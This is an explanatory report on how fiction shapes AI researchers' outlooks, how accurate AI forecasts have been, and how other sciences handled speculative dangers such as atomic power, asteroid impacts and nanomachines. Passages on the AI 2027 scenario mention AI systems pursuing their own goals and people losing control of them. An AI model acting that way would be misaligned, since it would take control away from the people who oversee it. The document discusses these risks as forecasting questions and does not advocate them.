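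Fiction also affects who feels they belong in the field. One large British research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this to mean she should read them. Dillon thinks shared reading can hold a community together but may exclude people who don't know the books. If the books present similar futures, researchers may also adopt the same assumptions without noticing, although the study didn't test that.

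When participants talked about the societies their work might lead to, they mostly mentioned science fiction, including Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably alongside far more intelligent machines. Several also had to deal with well-known films when they explained their work to the public. They used the films as a starting point, sometimes by pointing out how little the films resembled their work.

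This was a pilot study, and it relied on what people remembered and were willing to say. A researcher may not notice an assumption that came from a film, or may remember a favourite childhood novel as more important than it was. Dillon says the six kinds of influence need further testing. The study shows that fiction is part of researchers' working lives, but it doesn't connect anyone's reading with a forecast. A study that did would have to ask a much larger group what they read and watch, collect dated predictions from them, and compare the errors of people who read a lot of science fiction with the errors of people who read none.

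### How fiction misleads doubters

A person who has learned about AI from films may also reject a danger because the film version is silly. The researcher who told O'Donovan and colleagues that they weren't worried about HAL 9000 or Skynet was probably right to dismiss those scenarios, but few researchers who worry about loss of control expect a computer to wake up and hate people. Suppose that story has a 0.1% chance of coming true, while a system pursuing a badly chosen goal has a 5% chance of causing the same disaster. Someone who rules out the film plot has ruled out only about a fiftieth of the danger.

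Rehak comes close to this mistake. He describes AGI as AI that would have motivation, consciousness and emotions, and finds no reliable evidence that anyone can build it with current computers. He may be right about consciousness, but the definition of AGI that scores systems on cognitive tests doesn't require feelings, and neither does an employer who wants AI to do a researcher's job. His argument leaves open whether a capable system without feelings could do great harm. Still, some scholars do make the weak version of the argument that he answers, as the papers about sentient machines show.

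Detailed stories can encourage this mistake even when they aren't films. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities from scenarios think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps is more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. An AI disaster might be an outcome with many unlikely routes. A reader could examine each route, correctly find it improbable, and never add up the probabilities.

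An event can also seem less likely when it is hard to imagine. In an experiment on a made-up disease, students who tried to imagine hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. Someone who hears an answer like the "whirling knives" of Carlsmith's colleague may lower their estimate, although the answer mainly shows that the colleague had no clear picture.

Doubters can still reasonably ask how a disaster would happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can show that an outcome is feasible, and one workable route is enough to do so. If people who fear AI had spent years looking for such a route and every attempt had depended on something impossible, their failure would be evidence against the danger. The low probability of any particular route they describe is much weaker evidence.

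## Whose forecasts of AI have been more accurate?

Since 2022, forecasters who expected rapid progress have mostly been more accurate about what AI systems can do than forecasters who doubted it, although nearly everyone guessed too low. Neither group has been clearly more accurate about how AI affects the economy and public life, and many of enthusiasts' older promises came true decades late or haven't come true yet. Almost all the scored forecasts come from people who thought about the question before answering, so they are better evidence about reasoned scepticism than about dismissal.

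### How to score a forecast

Researchers often score a probability by its squared error. If the event happens, they subtract the forecast from 1 and square the result. If it doesn't happen, they square the forecast itself. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Mellers and colleagues added up the errors for both outcomes, so their scale ran to 2.)

In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, had given this a 2.3% chance, and a group of specialists had given it 8.6%. The superforecasters' squared error was (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the specialists' was (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both groups did badly, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

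If AI had failed to reach the standard, the errors would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and both groups would have looked excellent. One event is therefore weak evidence of which group forecasts better. Events correctly given a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times, and those correctly given 8.6% happen about once in 12. Forecasters have to answer many questions before anyone can tell who is better, and the outcomes shouldn't all depend on the same thing.

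### The 2022 tournament

Both olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Participants had underestimated AI's performance on three well-known tests as well as at the olympiad.

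| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on all four, but these aren't independent tests. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that alone could explain every error in the table.

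The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better forecasts about AI may partly reflect a general confidence in their own subject.

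Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts mattered more than choosing between superforecasters and specialists.

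Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the long run, and the gap between them was widest on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100, from any cause, a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Their estimates for a lesser catastrophe were 20% and 9%.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most and least accurate quarters of participants held similar views on extinction. The olympiad result is a good reason to think superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that people with high estimates of extinction risk are better forecasters in general.

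The groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the movement's members worry about AI. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

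More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues survey a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The monthly surveys can show how people's forecasts change. The panel's members expect much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

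The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. For April and May 2026, the panel's organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a worker at the 90th percentile, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. If the panel did agree by then, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance of its coming by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40%, rather than 50%, by 2050.

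Nobody can score those dates yet, but events have already overtaken several of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. In the same survey, experts predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth experts had expected over eight months appeared in under three weeks.

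The panel had done worse on a coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader observed that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The experts' forecast was far too low, but a test with so few problems is a weak measure of how much AI had improved.

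The evidence from mathematics is firmer. Panel members forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI reached 94% in September 2026. He had expected 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most, but it was still more than three years too late.

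### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters on the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert said 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and a quarter less than 30%.

AI solved the first such problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. An expert who had said 81% therefore has a squared error of 0.04, and one who had said 30% has an error of 0.49. The median expert's error is 0.16, which seems fairly low.

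That score doesn't reflect a large error about timing. Someone who gave a 60% chance by 2040 and spread it evenly over the years would have given only about 4% to the first year, when it happened. Todd's forecast was 7% by December 2027. AI researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey in December 2024 were further off, with a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem of this kind.

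Who was right also depends on the exact wording of the question. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035, but on a question that required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. A proof by a mathematician working with Claude satisfies the panel's wording but not Metaculus's.

### The dispute over 23%

The panel's best-known number turned out not to mean what was first reported. The organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the first version of their report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Gizmodo repeated this figure as the probability experts gave to the companies' timeline coming true.

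But the question asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would vote for each scenario, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expert's forecast for "rapid" would then be 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), not 20%. An expert who expects a closely divided panel could give the same answer while holding quite different views about AI. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others may have done the same.

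Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes, and AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. The organisers answered that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that asking about a future vote let them score the answers. After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, so it doesn't undermine the forecasts of test scores, but the 23% is not a reliable estimate of what experts believe.

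### Forecasts for a single year

People who already expected AGI soon did well at predicting AI abilities one year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or social media posts about AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

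| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems (1 matches a human expert's reference result) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
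| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were about right overall, with one overestimate and one large underestimate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the participants answered after that, so they had a useful hint.

Participants underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that tripling a more recent figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Participants also expected the public to care roughly three times as much about AI as it did, perhaps because people absorbed in a subject expect others to notice it too.

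People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. One year may be too short to show a difference between the groups. Someone can also expect test scores to rise and still think human-level AI is far off, because the tests leave out most of what people do at work.

### How the scenario writers have done

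Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The story describes AI year by year up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a system playing at a strong human level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds more than it has so far.

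One good scenario is limited evidence, because readers picked it out after it had turned out well, and nobody keeps a list of the scenarios from 2021 that failed. Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a fairer test, since critics and supporters were watching from the day it appeared. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Many readers took the date in the title as the central forecast, but a note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the team's most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each of the next ten years, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive after it.

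*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures with what happened. It scored each prediction by pace, so a quantity that grew half as fast as predicted scored 0.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they used newer data to raise the estimate to about 75%.

The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the company reached about $20 billion. It also correctly predicted that consumer AI agents would struggle to find users while coding agents flourished. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees on that point and mentions disappointing results from a shopping feature OpenAI tried with Walmart.

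The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of their choices affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the estimated pace of progress from 65% of the forecast pace to 75% or more. The length of coding tasks AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the forecast they had meant to publish, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error. They disclosed both problems and released their spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculation.

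The authors have also moved their dates both earlier and later, as the table below shows. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year for AGI, with median dates somewhat later |
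| December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034, according to the group's new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Median for an automated coder is November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 |

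News outlets treated the move in December 2025 as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved the dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

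The latest revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. On this measure, the people whom critics accused of exaggerating had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress.

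METR's estimate is uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3x and 3x, and it guessed how much of the speed-up was due to AI rather than other causes. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to the report.

Under Carlsmith's rule, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. Forecasters should therefore change their minds when evidence arrives, however often that is, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. Surveys of AI experts violate this rule more clearly than the scenario writers do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates from one survey to the next. Forecasters who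 keep moving the same way are probably reacting too slowly, although different people answered each survey.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues also do well when they answer the same questions as other forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 in the survey for 2025. They were too optimistic about some tests, including RE-Bench. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and ruled on the results, kept his own place anonymous.

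These successful forecasts were about test scores, revenue and the speed of research. The scenario's most alarming claims are that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and that people will lose control of them. Correctly forecasting OpenAI's revenue provides little evidence for either claim.

### Promises that came late

Enthusiasts have been wrong often enough to explain why many researchers distrust them. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still cannot. The kind of conversing machine that Marvin Minsky had thought possible by 1974 did not arrive until the chatbots of the 2020s.

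In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since become good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and somebody has to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

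Driverless cars were also late. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024 after spending billions of dollars. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week by spring 2025. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

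More recent enthusiasts have a mixed record too. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes about ten predictions each year in his *State of AI Report* and grades them a year later. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), two of the ten most recently graded came true, five came partly true and three failed. The new list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so Benaich will have trouble grading that prediction.

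Most of these enthusiasts were right about the direction and wrong about the date, as Simon was about chess. But the list also makes enthusiasts look worse than doubters, regardless of accuracy, because enthusiasts name a year and readers can check whether the forecast came true by then. A forecast that AI won't replace radiologists "any time soon" can't be checked that way.

### What AI can do and what it changes

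Forecasters have been much better at predicting AI's broad effects on society than its abilities. Todd notes that most expected little effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and he thinks they were right. The consumer agents that disappointed their makers in 2025 and the public's lack of interest in AI as a political issue also fit the doubters' view. A new ability needs customers, changes to working habits and often legal permission before it affects many people, and this can take a long time, as it has in radiology.

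This is a modest success for doubters, because many believers made the same forecast. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. A forecast of no change is also easy to get right over a year or two, as the simple rules did in the 2022 tournament. Correctly predicting no effect by 2026 does not show that someone can predict whether AI will transform the economy in the 2030s.

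Revenue is the large exception, having grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* projected that by September 2026 the largest company in its scenario would have annualized revenue of $38 billion, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion. People were also using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. These figures contradict doubters who say AI is impressive in tests but useless in practice. Business spending on AI has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, though it has not yet produced a large change in total output or jobs.

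Todd also compares forecasts by the heads of AI companies with everyone else's, and concludes that what the company heads promised in six months usually came in six to eighteen. He chose which of their statements to include, and he shares their general view. His conclusion is still plausible for abilities such as coding and mathematics, where the panel's experts expected progress years later than it came. Most of the company heads' promises about curing diseases or transforming the economy are for later dates, so nobody can score them yet.

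### Why the scores don't measure dismissal

Readers can't tell from a low forecast, or from a low answer in a survey, how the person reached it. A superforecaster who gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance may have found the idea silly, or may have made the ordinary error of seeing how badly language models did at mathematics in 2022 and extending a slow trend. Some participants in the survey for 2025 guessed too low on Cybench for a reason unrelated to science fiction. They wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would worry regulators.

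People who take part in these projects have also agreed to think about the subject. Experts on the monthly panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation for the first three surveys. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued with each other for four months and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much.

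Karger and colleagues suspect that people on both sides looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since no one could embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This stubbornness can make forecasts worse, but people who have spent months answering an argument haven't dismissed it.

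The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk. The concerned group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. Someone who dismissed the risk without thinking about it might give an estimate as low as the sceptics' did, but the sceptics also considered what would change their minds.

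People who find speculative AI futures ridiculous rarely enter forecasting tournaments about them, so they leave no probabilities to score. The closest thing to a test is their public remarks. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics of the kind that arrived in 2026, and Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about the mathematics, but Todd selected the remark after knowing the result. Marcus also called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", though he has given detailed arguments against that scenario too. A fair count would cover every forecast that Marcus and other critics have mocked, including those that turned out to be wrong.

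## What happened when other sciences faced speculative dangers?

Most forecasts about AI are too recent to show the eventual harm from ignoring a warning or acting on one, but other sciences offer older examples. A leading physicist ridiculed atomic power twelve years before the first atomic bomb, and astronomers who worried about asteroids were laughed at. Chemists rejected the idea of self-replicating nanomachines, which nobody has yet built. Climate scientists have debated whether the fear of sounding dramatic makes their predictions too mild.

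### Nuclear energy

Scientists discussed atomic energy for nearly forty years before anyone could release it in large amounts. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might only be waiting for a detonator, and by 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, usually discouraged such talk. In September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine".

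Newspapers reported Rutherford's remark in several versions. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes one in which he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. *Splitting of the Atom* (Otago Daily Times, 1933) omitted those limits and appeared under the words "A theory exploded".

Rutherford had a good technical reason. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms at his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. Several American scientists agreed with him, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed.

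Historians disagree about whether Rutherford believed what he said. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) describes John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford deliberately played the prospect down because he foresaw a terrible weapon. Rutherford had said in 1916 that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he also told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. But in a public lecture in 1936 he said slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", which he probably wouldn't have announced if he were trying to keep the prospect secret. He more likely meant roughly what he said about protons and kept an open mind about the rest.

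The physicist Leo Szilard read a summary of the 1933 speech, and according to the Nuclear Museum it prompted his idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. About 80 doublings would be enough to use up a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's arithmetic about protons didn't apply, because the reaction would supply its own neutrons.

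However, Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. The examples in his 1934 patent used beryllium and carbon, which would not have worked, and relied on particles that nobody had found. A physicist who read the patent in 1935 could reasonably have put it aside.

An experiment changed physicists' minds. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts. A chain reaction would still be possible only if the split also released spare neutrons. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, tells how Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi passed on Szilard's concern. Fermi explained that he thought the possibility was remote, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied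 that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. They disagreed only about whether the probability was high enough to act on.

The years of disbelief before 1939 probably did little harm, since nobody could have built a reactor or a bomb without knowing about fission. The disbelief may even have been lucky, because Fermi's group in Rome had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934 and had probably split it without realising. If they had understood their results, Germany would have had several more years before the war to work on a bomb.

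Szilard's early start did help him once fission was known. The historian Weart writes that he alone had concentrated on nuclear energy and secrecy for more than five years. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, studied his efforts as a possible precedent for AI, and *New report* (2015), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), summarises her conclusions. Szilard persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several countries then began weapons programmes. Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project, but it fell far behind for other reasons. His and Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt led to a government committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the American programme's later acceleration. Szilard foresaw the danger years early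 but had only a modest effect on what governments did.

### Asteroid impacts

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found a layer of clay from the time of the extinction that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the earth's crust but more common in asteroids.

Many geologists resisted the idea, partly because it was so dramatic. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) quotes the geologist Anthony Hallam, who wrote in 1981 that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for familiar causes. Geologists had spent more than a century explaining the earth's history by slow processes, and they associated sudden catastrophes with biblical floods. Hallam's better argument was that independent evidence for events in space was much harder to find. In 1991 geologists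 identified a buried crater in Mexico of the right size and age, which largely answered that objection.

In 1992, a group of scientists that NASA had assembled at Congress's request estimated the danger of another asteroid impact. Their chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* put the chance of an impact that might end civilisation at very roughly 1 in 10,000 during a human lifetime. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro calculated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people. Together, these figures give a person alive in the early 1990s about a 1 in 56,000 chance of dying in an impact. The Southwest Research Institute puts the chance of dying in a tornado at a similar 1 in 60,000.

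People still laughed at warnings about near-Earth objects. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's work on these objects, on "the giggle factor". When astronomers said that the objects could be dangerous and that someone should look for them, people would ask when the last one had hit. They seemed to be asking for a base rate, and the right record for that was craters, because a few centuries of records contain almost no evidence about an event that happens once in several hundred thousand years.

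In 1993 Carolyn and Gene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet on course for Jupiter. Its fragments struck the planet in July 1994 while astronomers watched, and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The following year NASA promised Congress that it would find all potentially dangerous objects by 2005. But it spent only about $2 million a year on the search, and by 2000 it was years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. That year American astronomers were still complaining about the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh off the danger.

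Meanwhile, NASA had set itself the narrower goal in 1998 of finding 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Morrison (2004), who had led the original study, reported that astronomers had found more than half. Scientific American's *Asteroid Hunter Gives an Update on the Threat of Near Earth Objects* later put the number known at almost 1,000, none of them heading for the earth. It also credits Hollywood films and astronomers' outreach with making the public aware of the danger, so in this case fiction helped people take a real risk seriously.

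No large asteroid hit the earth while governments hesitated, so the delay killed no one. On the 1992 estimate, the chance of a catastrophic impact in the six years before NASA's 1998 programme was only about 1 in 125,000. Raising the alarm did little harm either. Astronomers were embarrassed once, in March 1998, when they announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might strike in 2028 and withdrew the warning a day later. Chapman (1998) wrote *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* as part of a study of that episode. An asteroid search is an unusually easy response to a speculative danger, because it costs little and can show that the danger is absent. AI researchers have no comparable way to rule out loss of control.

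### Self-replicating nanomachines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by placing atoms and molecules precisely. Some could build copies of themselves, and Drexler imagined one that made a copy every 1,000 seconds. If its copies did the same, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the earth if they didn't run out of material. The danger that such machines might consume all living things became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, one of the texts that Field's participants read, brought the fear to a wide audience in 2000.

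The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so a machine would need more tiny "fingers" to control them than there is room for. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler answered in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, work without them.

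Drexler and Smalley finished the argument in a trade magazine in December 2003 (reprinted in Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, points out that Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But Smalley then asked how these could work without water, and how machines that worked in water could make steel or silicon. Drexler said his machines would use a different, dry chemistry, in which mechanical arms pressed molecules together. He had calculations for this but no working example, and Smalley ended the exchange by accusing him of frightening children.

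Smalley first objected to a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed, but his later questions were good. His scepticism was reasoned, though mixed with irritation about how the subject looked to the public. Each man accused the other of endangering support for the field.

Nanotechnology researchers had a lot of government support to protect. Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reported that American policy excluded molecular assembly, and that Drexler feared this was hampering discussion. The New Atlantis (2004) described how Modzelewski, an industry advocate, attacked Drexler's "fantasies" while promoting modest products such as stain-resistant trousers. It argued that the politicians who voted for the money were thinking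 of Drexler's machines rather than these products. If that is right, researchers benefited from Drexler's vision and then disowned it when it also caused fear. This looks like the boundary-work that Gieryn described.

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so none has escaped. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the futurist Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease, but so far it has not. Drexler, who had raised the fear, argued in 2004 that molecular factories wouldn't need free-living machines that copy themselves, so he came to think that people could easily avoid the danger.

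The sceptics have therefore done better than the believers on timing. It is less clear whether they were right about what is possible, because governments funded very little work on assemblers. But any country or company could have tried in the past forty years, and nobody has built even a crude assembler, which suggests that the task is far harder than Drexler's supporters thought. The alarm doesn't seem to have done much harm, since research on materials and medicines went ahead under the name "nanotechnology". If assemblers are possible after all, dismissing them may have delayed both their benefits and any work on making them safe.

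### Climate science and "least drama"

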